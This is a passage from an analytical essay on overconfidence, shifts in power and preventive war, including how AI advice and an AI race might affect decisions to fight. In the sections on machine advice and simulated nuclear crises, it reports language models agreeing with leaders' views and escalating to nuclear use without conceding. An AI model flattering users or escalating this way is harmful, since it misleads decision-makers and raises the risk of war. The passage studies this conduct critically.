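A government may also have an illusion of control, believing it can decide how long a war lasts or who joins in. It then underestimates its losses from the war and offers too little, like the government in the earlier example that sent robots without expecting the enemy to bomb its cities.

People can be overconfident in one way and not in another. Moore and Healy found in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* that on difficult tasks people overestimate how well they did but wrongly believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks the pattern reverses. A general might therefore expect too much of his own army in a difficult operation without overrating it relative to the enemy's.

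### Evidence from wargames and officials

In 2006 the political scientist Dominic Johnson and colleagues published experiments in which about 200 people played wargames against each other on computers. Players led fictional countries in a dispute over diamonds and predicted beforehand how they would rank. On average they expected to do better than they did, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. The researchers also measured testosterone, but couldn't separate its effect from other differences between the sexes.

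*Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) cites these wargames as evidence that overconfidence causes war. But the experimenters did not assign confidence at random, so a competitive temperament could have caused both the high expectations and the attacks. Losing a game also has far milder consequences than losing a war.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, all attending advanced military education programmes. Each participant estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

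Statements that officials thought 90 percent likely to be true were true only 57 percent of the time. When officials were certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman scored each answer by its squared distance from the truth, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 90 percent scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, while someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68 percent of officials would have scored better by always saying 50 percent. Officials could tell which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence hurt their scores more than this knowledge helped.

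The officials also tended to believe whatever statement they read. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the two average estimates should have added up to 100 percent but came to 110. If the same tendency applied when two rival governments each asked their staff whether they would win, their estimates would add up to 1.1. A deal would still be possible with C at 0.3, but not if C fell below 0.1.

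The officials answered quickly and had little at stake, so the survey measures intuition more than considered policy. It also tested their knowledge of world affairs, not their confidence in their own armies. Careful staff work may remove some of the bias. Friedman cites a study in which 1,514 real forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts turned out to be too cautious. But leaders don't always wait for such work. Friedman's example is the Bush administration, which did little systematic analysis of the long-term risks of invading Iraq and assumed it could easily stabilise the country afterwards.

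### When overconfidence pays

If overconfidence leads to defeat, we might expect overconfident states to die out. Johnson and colleagues tested this in a computer simulation of 50 states on a grid of 900 provinces. Each state estimates its neighbours' strength correctly, but its estimate of its own strength is the true value multiplied by a fixed confidence factor, which is 1 for an accurate state. It attacks the neighbour it is most likely to beat if it estimates its chances as better than even, and the winner takes a province from the loser.

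Across 200 simulation runs, overconfident states tended to take over. In one typical run, the survivors overrated their own strength about fourfold, though extremely overconfident states did badly. Overconfident states lose more wars than others, but they fight so many that some win several in a row, and each conquest makes the next one easier. They also tend to attack a weak neighbour at the same time as other states, which splits its defences.

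Overconfident states gain a larger advantage when states demand better odds before they attack. If every state waits until it thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, a state that judges its odds accurately passes up wars that it would win 60 percent of the time, while an overconfident state fights them. When states are willing to attack at worse than even odds, cautious states do better.

The states in this simulation can't bargain, offer concessions when threatened, or form defensive alliances, and they can gain territory only by conquest. The result is therefore weak evidence that overconfidence helps modern governments. Johnson and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may have survived from earlier times but bring no benefit today.

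Overconfidence would do less harm to the state that has it if war were cheaper. Suppose a state has a 30 percent chance of winning a prize worth 1. It gains 0.2 on average by fighting if the war costs it 0.1, but loses 0.1 on average if the war costs it 0.4. At the lower cost, a state that wrongly thinks it is more likely to win than its opponent may still gain by fighting, so it has less reason to learn from its mistakes.

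### Hindsight and the invasion of Ukraine

A defeat does not prove that the loser was overconfident. Collins notes in *Overconfidence* that stories of someone's downfall often blame overconfidence that nobody had measured beforehand. According to Johnson and colleagues, states that started wars have lost between a quarter and a half of them since 1500, and a majority since 1945. Even such a long record can mislead, because a government that correctly puts its chances at 60 percent will lose 40 percent of the time, and one that has a lot to gain may sensibly fight at worse odds.

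A single defeat is even weaker evidence of overconfidence. Suppose every government that goes to war thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning. Half of them are right, and the other half have a 50 percent chance. If one of these governments loses, the probability that it was overconfident rises only from 50 to 62.5 percent.

Russia's plan for invading Ukraine in February 2022 is better evidence of overconfidence than the result alone, because it reveals some of what its planners expected. Russia sent airborne troops to seize an airfield outside Kyiv and armoured columns towards the capital, then withdrew from the area after about five weeks. Two days into the invasion, a Russian state news agency briefly published an article celebrating victory. The plan and the article suggest that Moscow expected little resistance, although President Putin's private estimates remain unknown.

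Outsiders made a similar mistake. Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 100 insiders, reports that the CIA and Britain's MI6 foresaw the invasion but treated a swift Russian takeover as certain. Neither agency had a stake in a Russian victory, so wishful thinking can't explain their error. The evidence at the time may well have made a quick victory likely, but it didn't make one certain, because Ukraine's willingness to fight was hard for anyone to measure in advance.

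Moscow was in a better position than Washington to know the state of the Russian army. It could have discovered the poor training and supply problems, but officers in an authoritarian system have good reason to hide such things from their superiors. Putin may therefore have drawn a reasonable conclusion from inaccurate reports. If so, he was overconfident partly in the reports themselves.

Motives other than overconfidence could also explain Putin's invasion of Ukraine. He may have feared that Ukraine would grow stronger and move closer to NATO, or his ideology or concern for his legacy may have made control of Ukraine worth heavy losses to him. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose control of Ukraine was worth 1 to him and the existing situation was worth 0.3. If he expected a 90 percent chance of victory and losses of 0.1, war was worth 0.8, and he would attack. If he expected a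 50 percent chance and losses of 0.3, war was worth only 0.2, and he would hold back. But if he expected the existing situation to deteriorate until it was worth 0.1, he would attack even with the less optimistic estimates.

Overconfidence best explains the form of the invasion, which relied on a quick collapse. It explains less well why the war was still going on four and a half years later, since events had disproved the early expectations within weeks. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin planned to meet with CIA director but decided against it* (2026) relays an anonymous source's account of CIA director John Ratcliffe's visit to Moscow. According to the source, Ratcliffe urged Russia to make a deal because its military and economic position was getting worse, and Putin dropped plans to meet him after learning of this message. If the account is accurate, Putin may have been avoiding bad news,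 but he may also have disagreed with the assessment or not wanted to look weak.

### Weapons without a combat record

Overconfidence is more likely with a new weapon, because nobody has yet seen it fail in battle. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that arms races are most dangerous at the beginning, when leaders don't understand the new weapons. It adds that leaders tend to see AI as a contest that one side wins outright, so a government that thinks its military AI is well ahead may feel invincible.

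Suppose A has a 50 percent chance of winning with its old weapons and an 80 percent chance if a new AI system works. If A's advisers are 90 percent sure the system will work, they put A's chance of winning at 77 percent. If such confident judgements are right only 57 percent of the time, as in Friedman's survey, A's actual chance is about 67 percent. In the earlier one-offer example, an error of 10 percentage points raises the risk of war from 25 to 50 percent.

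This problem should shrink as governments see the weapons in use. Small drones have been used for years in Ukraine, and both sides used AI to find targets in the 2026 war with Iran, in which American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. But success against a weaker opponent can create false confidence. AI Frontiers predicts that rival military AI systems will first clash directly in a real crisis, because no government will reveal beforehand what its systems can do.

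### Advice from machines

Leaders may also trust a machine's judgement too much. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, expect governments to make more direct use of existing AI systems when they decide whether to go to war. Some systems might respond to an attack automatically, while others would predict threats or recommend actions to leaders. People tend to accept a computer's output, which researchers call automation bias. Erskine and Miller think that fluent language models strengthen this tendency, because users imagine that the models seek the truth and weigh moral questions as a person would.

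Their claim that language models cannot exercise judgement is debatable. But people can also trust a capable adviser too much, especially on matters such as an enemy's morale, where it has little evidence.

AI Frontiers argues that leaders are unlikely to defer to AI on nuclear war because they rarely lack confidence in their judgement. It notes that Presidents Biden and Xi easily agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. This is persuasive about the final decision, but analysts may rely on AI for the estimates a leader reads before making it. A confident leader can also welcome advice that agrees with him and ignore the rest.

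Language models often agree with their users, which makes overconfidence worse. A leader who tells a model that he expects to win may take its agreement as independent confirmation, although it has only repeated his own view.

Advice can also be too uniform. Suppose five analysts work independently and each has a 70 percent chance of being right about whether an enemy will resist. The majority will be right 84 percent of the time, and all five will be wrong only about once in 400 cases. If all five instead rely on the same model, which is also right 70 percent of the time, they will all be wrong together in 30 percent of cases. Their agreement might seem reassuring, but it would provide no more evidence than the model's answer alone. Between rival governments, uniform advice could help as a shared forecast would, but a model that exaggerated each side's chances to that side would drive their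 estimates further apart.

AI might instead correct overconfidence. Friedman had a randomly chosen group of officials spend an average of two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. They scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better), almost entirely because they became more cautious. That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but they still did worse than someone who answered 50 percent to every question. Software could give officials this kind of feedback throughout their careers.

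An AI assistant could also make analysts consider more than one explanation. In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. An assistant that asked the analysts how likely each use was might have made them less certain.

Whether this kind of advice helps depends partly on what officials tell the machine. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to act as a national leader and rate its willingness to order a military intervention from 0 to 100. The experiment varied seven facts in each of five scenarios, including the odds of a quick victory, public support and expected deaths. The average score was 35 across 64,000 answers, 100 for each of the 640 versions.

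Raising the stated odds of victory from at most 30 percent to at least 70 percent added 23 points, and strong public support added 26. Military deaths, civilian deaths, economic damage and international condemnation each mattered much less. In a scenario that closely resembles Russia's position in early 2022, with 190,000 troops on a neighbour's border and a plan to take its capital within ten days, better odds added 25 points.

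The model could not check those odds. If overconfident generals supplied them, the model would return a stronger case for war that seemed to come from an impartial source. But better odds lowered the score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the four other models tested. Average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a government's choice of model could matter as much as the facts it supplied.

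### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Single questions can't show how a model behaves when an opponent responds. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) therefore had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Both models moved at the same time. On each turn, they assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each action on a scale that the models did not see, with 450 for using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

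At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model chose it deliberately only once. The other two times, a random accident turned a lesser nuclear action into all-out war. The simulation included such accidents to imitate the confusion of war.

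| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Average underestimate of opponent's next action | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | −6 points | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 43 points | 0% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | −55 points | 25% | 38% |

The forecasts are the study's closest measure of overconfidence, and they don't show a general bias. Only GPT-5.2 regularly predicted that its opponents would be milder than they were. Gemini predicted that they would be harsher, and Claude's errors nearly balanced out. Payne also reports an "optimism bias" of 135 to 179 points for all three models, but this covers only the turns on which a model underestimated its opponent, so even an unbiased forecaster would appear optimistic.

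Some individual games look more like the human pattern. In one, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In another, Claude wrote that its analytical approach "may create overconfidence in managing nuclear dynamics", but still made a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn.

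The rules may account for much of the escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. The instructions also described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and in some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. A model that escalated may therefore have been playing its assigned role well rather than misjudging a war. No people played the same games for comparison, but Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

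Simulations like these can show how a particular model responds to a role, a deadline or a set of odds, and researchers can repeat them thousands of times before a government relies on that model. GPT-5.2 would have looked consistently restrained if researchers had tested it only without deadlines. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not fully explain the change in its behavior.

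Experiments with language models can't show how often governments would go to war, because a model has no life or office to lose, and real decisions involve advisers, allies and political rivals who may object. To learn how AI affects governments, researchers would have to give officials the same crisis with and without a model's advice, and record how likely they think victory is as well as what they choose.

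## Fast shifts in power and preventive war

Two governments can agree on who would win a war today and still fight if both expect the odds to change soon. The side that expects to become weaker may start a preventive war while it still has the advantage. In a pre-emptive war, by contrast, a state strikes because it thinks its enemy is about to attack.

Preventive war can happen even when nobody is overconfident or badly informed. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that in models where hidden information is the only cause of war, a government that knew its opponent's strength would always rather make concessions than fight, however much it had to concede. Britain in the 1930s does not fit these models well, because learning more about Hitler made war more likely. British leaders were at first unsure what he wanted, and offered him more and more. After he occupied what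 remained of Czechoslovakia in 1939, they were surer of his aims and less willing to satisfy him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, he saw no way of accommodating him.

### Powell's condition

Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, such as the annual revenue from an oilfield. A makes the offers. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes the prize in both periods. A's chance of winning is 0.8 in the first period and 0.4 in the second, and war costs each side 0.15 whenever it happens.

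A can expect (2 × 0.8) − 0.15 = 1.45 from attacking now. If A waits, the most it can get in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period, B could expect 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45 from war, so A has to offer B 0.45 and keeps 0.55. Waiting is worth up to 1.55, so A doesn't attack.

If machines halve each side's cost to 0.075, attacking is worth 1.525 to A, but waiting is worth only 1.475 because B will accept no less than 0.525 in the second period. A therefore attacks, even though the two governments agree about the odds in both periods.

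If A's chance of winning is p₁ now and p₂ later, A attacks when

2p₁ − p₂ − 1 > C,

where C is a share of one period's prize. The left side is 0.2 in this example, so there is peace when C is 0.3 and war when C is 0.15. Cheaper fighting can therefore cause a war even when neither side has any secrets.

Under Powell's own, more general condition, bargaining fails when the rising state's prospects in a war improve from one period to the next by more than the two states would save by staying at peace. With the cheaper machines, B could expect 0.325 from a war in the first period and 0.525 from a war in the second. This improvement of 0.2 exceeds the 0.15 that the two states would save by staying at peace.

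Both sides would do better than fighting now if B could bind itself to accept 0.4 in the second period. A would get 1.6 by waiting, and B would get more than the 0.325 it can expect from war now. But once B is stronger, it can get 0.525 by threatening to fight, and A has no way to hold it to 0.4.

Powell also considers states that divide the prize every period forever and care almost as much about the future as the present. If war permanently destroys a fraction d of the prize, the declining state attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d).

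| Share of the prize that war destroys | Fall in A's chance of winning that leads to war |
|---|---|
| 30% | More than 43 percentage points |
| 20% | More than 25 points |
| 10% | More than 11 points |
| 5% | More than 5 points |

Few changes in military power move the odds by 43 points in one step, but a new weapon might well move them by 5.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Suppose the prize lasts three periods, and war again costs each side 0.15. If A's chance of winning drops from 0.8 to 0.4 after the first period, attacking at once is worth 2.25 to A and waiting 1.95, so A attacks. If its chance instead falls to 0.6 in the second period and 0.4 in the third, waiting is worth 2.35, so A does not attack. The gradual decline leaves A strong enough in the second period to bargain for a good share of the remaining prize.

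Concessions can themselves shift power, as Finland feared in 1939 and Armenia had reason to fear in 2020. But Powell discusses Fearon's result that two sides can keep adjusting the border without a war if each slice of territory adds only a little to the receiving side's strength. Bargaining breaks down when some feature of the ceded land, such as a mountain pass, makes that side's odds of winning jump. In Powell's version, the jump has to exceed the thresholds in the table above, so giving up a few small islands would rarely be enough unless war cost very little.

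### Arming openly and in secret

In these examples, B grows stronger whatever it does, as a country might through economic growth. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large and rapid shifts come instead from decisions to arm, and that rivals can deter those decisions by threatening to attack. This deterrence depends on whether rivals can detect the arming in time.

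One change to the example above shows this. Suppose B chooses at the outset whether to arm. If B arms, A's chance of winning falls to 0.4 in the second period; otherwise it stays at 0.8. War costs each side 0.075. If A can see B arming, A will attack, and B will get 0.325 minus whatever it spent on weapons. If B doesn't arm, A will offer it 0.325 over the two periods, since B could get that much by fighting. Arming would only waste B's money, so B doesn't arm and there is no war.

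A low cost of war helps keep the peace here because it makes A's threat to attack believable. If war cost each side 0.15, A would rather wait than attack, and B would arm as long as the weapons cost it less than 0.2.

Now suppose A can't see whether B has armed. B would always arm if A never attacked, and would never arm if A always attacked, which would leave A with nothing to prevent. In the stable outcome, B therefore arms only some of the time, and A attacks only some of the time. An armed B can take 0.4 more from A than an unarmed B could, so A is willing to attack if 0.4 times the probability that B has armed is at least C. B is willing to arm if 0.4 times the probability of escaping attack is at least the price of the weapons.

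| Price of arming for B | C | Chance that B arms | Chance that A attacks | Attacks that hit an unarmed B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 37.5% | 25% | 62.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 37.5% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 12.5% | 75% | 87.5% |

When weapons are cheaper, B is more tempted to arm, and only a greater risk of attack will keep it from always arming. A therefore attacks more often. When war is cheaper, A attacks on weaker evidence, so more of its attacks hit B when B has not armed. Debs and Monteiro also conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit states that are not arming.

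Better monitoring can prevent both kinds of attack. If B's weapons cost 0.3, A can deter B from arming by catching just over a quarter of its attempts. If they cost 0.1, A has to catch more than three quarters, and if they cost 0.02, more than 95 percent. A would therefore need almost perfect monitoring to deter B from buying cheap weapons that are easy to hide, such as small drones. But a secret purchase of drones will seldom change the odds of winning a whole war by 40 percentage points.

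The argument assumes that B arms so that it can demand more. But a government that expects an attack whatever it does may arm to defend itself, and threatening it will then encourage it to arm.

### Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2026

Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and UN inspectors were absent from 1998 until November 2002. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon before the end of the decade. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had not restarted it.

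The US government had also expected a cheap war. At the end of 2002 the White House budget director put the cost at $50–60 billion, but the United States eventually spent more than $800 billion on operations in Iraq. In the model, a government that expects a low cost of war (C) will attack on weaker evidence. Saddam Hussein added to the doubt about Iraq's weapons because he didn't want to look weak to Iran.

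This explanation doesn't fit the Iraq war perfectly, however. Inspectors were back in Iraq when the United States attacked, and they had reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. If the American government had worried only that it couldn't see what Iraq was doing, it would have had good reason to give the inspectors a few more months. This suggests that American leaders were too sure of their own intelligence, or that they wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for other reasons, perhaps including the cost of containing him, which Coe emphasises.

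The war with Iran raises the further problem that one preventive attack may lead to another. Until June 2025, international inspectors could measure Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. They put it at about 440 kilograms. That month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer say where the uranium was. The United States and Israel attacked again at the end of February 2026.

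In the hidden-arming example, suppose weapons cost B 0.1 and A can catch 90 percent of attempts to arm. B doesn't arm, and A has no reason to attack. A bombing raid that destroys equipment can make it harder for A to judge whether it needs another. If B responds by expelling the inspectors and A can then catch only half of the attempts, A will attack half the time even when it has detected nothing.

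Powell's condition may explain the timing better. Israel had badly weakened Iran's Lebanese ally Hezbollah in 2024, the Assad government in Syria had fallen that December, and Israeli strikes had damaged Iran's air defences. Iran could expect to recover some of this strength, so its enemies' unusually good chance of winning would not last. If that chance was 0.9 and would soon fall to 0.6, the left side of the condition is again 0.2.

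Neither explanation is certain. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and Iran's enemies also objected to its missiles, its armed allies and its system of government. Iran's cheap drones increased the harm it could do to an attacker, but not by enough to deter the United States and Israel.

### The race for advanced AI

AI could shift power much faster than oil money or population growth. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that a small lead might grow into a large one as each generation of AI helps to build the next. Some writers believe that the leading state could gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to secure whatever outcomes it wanted indefinitely. The leader would probably have to overcome a nuclear deterrent first, and it is doubtful whether AI could do that.

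Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, writes that a state could feel compelled to strike first, even on incomplete information, if it thought a rival would soon be able to disable its nuclear weapons or launch unstoppable cyberattacks. During the Cold War, the superpowers had years to work out ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to build contacts between their armed forces. Brundage argues that AI could change the balance of power within weeks or months.

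*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses this logic to argue against racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power. If they are right, rival governments can see this too, and those that put their survival first have reason to attack before the leading country builds it.

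Rendall and colleagues think a nuclear power might take that risk, as the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. They consider this most likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A state that didn't dare to bomb its rival's data centres might still try to cut off its rival's chip supply.

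Brundage describes another danger, a "flash war", which could happen without any expected shift in power. Automated systems would react to each other so quickly that people couldn't stop the escalation. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection, argues that wars don't start by accident and says the historical evidence for this is strong. But that evidence comes only from cases in which people had time to decide.

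### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of attack to keep the peace, an idea they call "mutually assured AI malfunction". *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes it as an analogue of nuclear deterrence, in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI, so no state would make one. Debs and Monteiro likewise expect the threat of attack to deter states from arming when arming is visible.

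AI fits that case poorly. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by one of the three RAND commentators, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. AI also has no obvious threshold at which to attack, whereas a nuclear programme passes recognisable stages, such as enriching uranium to weapons grade.

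The cost of arming is also unusual here because a data centre earns money from civilian customers. In the earlier example, B didn't arm because A would have attacked and B would have wasted its money. If a data centre has paid for itself by the time anyone attacks, the threat of attack gives its owner much less reason not to build it. The threat would then deter construction only if an attack would do enough damage to outweigh years of economic benefits.

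A narrower version of the idea is more plausible. Spies and hackers might delay a particular project without stopping a country's AI industry, and fear of such delays could make governments more careful. But a delay of a few months would do little to reassure a rival that expected to fall behind permanently.

### Why leaders might hold back

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, analyse three scenarios and conclude that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues were similarly sceptical in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

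Powell's condition suggests one reason why a monopolist would be the more dangerous of the two. Suppose a state with AGI would win a war with probability 0.9 now, but only 0.5 once its rival catches up. In the two-period model, the left side of the condition is 0.3, so the state attacks if C is less than that. A state whose odds will fall from 0.5 to 0.1 faces an equally large decline, but the left side is −0.1, so it never attacks. This weaker state's rival can still offer it a lot in the first period, whereas a monopolist already expects to win nearly everything, so its rival can't add much. If the prize lasts for three periods, the left side is 0.7 for the monopolist and 0.3 for the weaker state, so the weaker state may also attack, but the monopolist still has the stronger reason.

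Leaders may also not believe that a shift is coming. Rendall and colleagues expect many to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they experience it. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. AI's recent results in mathematics make such doubts harder to sustain. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content for the United States to reach AGI first. They could plan to copy it and put it to better use, in which case they would gain more from spying than from bombing. They might also doubt that the American government could control an AGI that a private company had built.

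An attack could also fail. A state would have to find and destroy the important data centres, and copies of an AI model might survive elsewhere. Cyberattacks would be less provocative, but Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether they would work. Since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, either could respond to an attack by devastating the other, whether or not the attack succeeded.

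A rough calculation shows how likely ruin from a rival's AI would have to be before attacking was less risky than waiting. Suppose an attack carries a 20 percent chance of nuclear war and, if there is no nuclear war, a 50 percent chance of stopping the rival's programme. Let r be the chance that the rival's AI would ruin the attacker's country if nobody stopped it. The total risk of ruin is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5 × r) if the leader attacks and r if the leader waits, so attacking is less risky only if r is more than one third.

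That is a high bar for a technology whose military effects nobody has seen. But leaders act on their own estimate of r, whether or not it is accurate. Mueller's central point is that deterrence depends less on the speed of progress towards AGI and its real consequences than on what decision-makers believe about them. The newsletter Import AI drew a similar lesson from *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a revised version of Burdette and Demelash's paper. It noted an awkward choice for people who advise governments on AI, because telling officials how powerful AI may become also gives them a reason to attack a rival's AI.

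### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller thinks major wars between great powers will remain the easiest to deter, because the losses they would bring are so obvious. He worries more about limited acts such as sabotage, cyberattacks or the assassination of researchers, which seem to risk smaller losses and are easier to deny. Small attacks can still grow into wars. If each had a 2 percent chance of doing so, ten would carry about an 18 percent chance of war.

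He groups the ways of preventing such attacks under three headings. "Protect and preempt" means making an attack less likely to succeed, for example by hardening data centres, hiding them or building spares. It also includes striking the enemy's means of attack first, which could itself start a war. "Threaten and respond" means deterring an attack with retaliation that would outweigh the attacker's gains. "Reassure and reward" means making peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology or being open about how it works.

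Suppose a state thinks it will lose 0.3 by falling behind in AI. It would lose 0.02 by carrying out sabotage, which has an even chance of preventing the larger loss. There is a 25 percent chance that the victim will identify the state and retaliate, in which case the state would lose another 0.4. The table shows how each approach could change the decision.

| Change | Expected benefit of sabotage | Expected cost | Net value to the attacker |
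|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Better protection cuts the chance of success to 30% | 0.09 | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| Better detective work raises the chance of retaliation to 40% | 0.15 | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| Reassurance cuts the feared loss to 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.02 |

Each approach has its own difficulty. A defender has to pay for protection in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever is still exposed. A threat of retaliation is unlikely to deter an attacker that expects to stay hidden, or that doubts its victim would risk a wider war over a damaged data centre. Reassurance takes time, because governments judge a rival more by its reputation and actions than by its promises. But Mueller warns against neglecting it, citing Japan in 1941 as an example of how a government that sees no future in peace may attack even at terrible odds.

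The approaches can also work against each other. A state could reassure its rivals by leaving its data centres open to attack, but it would give up protection. Sharing technology may calm a rival but also make it better at attacking. Mueller finds fewer drawbacks in improving the ability to identify attackers and in building spare capacity that threatens nobody. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops the idea of spare capacity. It recommends that the United States prioritise withstanding shocks on the way to AGI, whatever the pace of progress, and doesn't present this as a way to win the race or slow it down.

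Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. This advice is easy to follow, but the American government has little influence over how AGI is described. AI companies have good reason to call their technology world-changing, because doing so attracts investors, and foreign governments hear these claims too.

### Promises from a state that is pulling ahead

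A preventive war over AI would be unnecessary if the leading state could prove that it would not misuse its lead. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments. Patell and Guest examine in detail how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it had the power to.

They identify two obstacles. The first is that a penalty large enough to enforce a promise today may be too small once power has shifted. In the two-period example with cheap war, B promised to accept 0.4 but could later get 0.525, so a penalty above 0.125 would make it keep its promise. If AI made B so strong that A's later chance of winning was 0.1, B could get 0.825, and the penalty would have to exceed 0.425. The usual penalties might also shrink as the leader's power grew. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise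 to an adversary, especially if they benefited, and other countries would have fewer ways to retaliate against a state that dominated them.

The second obstacle is that intentions change, so even an honest promise from the current president would not guarantee that American intentions stay benign. Leaders lose elections, and power may alter the ambitions of those who stay in office. If American intentions had a 90 percent chance of remaining benign through each four-year term, they would have only a 59 percent chance of remaining benign for 20 years.

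Some of Patell and Guest's proposals are meant to limit what the leader can do. Its companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave, or it could use hardware that prevents models from having certain capabilities. A model that refused to help with conquest would give rivals a guarantee that soldiers and weapons don't. But the leader could retrain the model or build another. Rivals would need to check which version was running, which would require the same intrusive inspections as an agreement to limit AI.

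Even an imperfect promise can prevent a war. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use one to destroy other states. If a leader puts each of these at 80 percent, the risk of ruin is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent, which is above the one-third threshold that justifies an attack in the calculation above. If American restraint lowered the last figure to 50 percent, the risk would be 32 percent, just below the threshold. The promise also needs to last only until the rival catches up.

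States that can't make such promises credible can still try to keep the shift in power small. If B shared enough of its technology that A's chance of winning fell from 0.8 to 0.6 instead of to 0.4, the left side of the two-period condition would be zero, and A would have no reason to attack however cheap war became. But B would give up part of its lead, and A could use the technology for its own weapons.

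## Offence, defence and nuclear deterrence

In the examples so far, a state has had the same chance of winning whether it attacks or defends. In real wars, these chances can differ greatly. Armies often assume that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength to break through, and a state that attacks a nuclear power must expect nuclear retaliation however well its army fights. The defender's advantage and the threat of nuclear retaliation have both helped to deter wars, and AI could weaken or strengthen either.

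### The security dilemma

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to take and destroy compared with how hard it is to hold and protect. Suppose A and B each have forces worth 100, and an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win. A can double its forces without threatening B, because it would need 300 to conquer B. Now suppose an attacker needs only 0.8 times the defender's strength. A needs 125 to be safe from B's 100. But with 125, A could conquer B, so B needs about 156 to be safe, and then A needs about 195. Both can be safe at once only if an attacker needs more strength than the defender to win.

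In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma's severity depends on the offence-defence balance and on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
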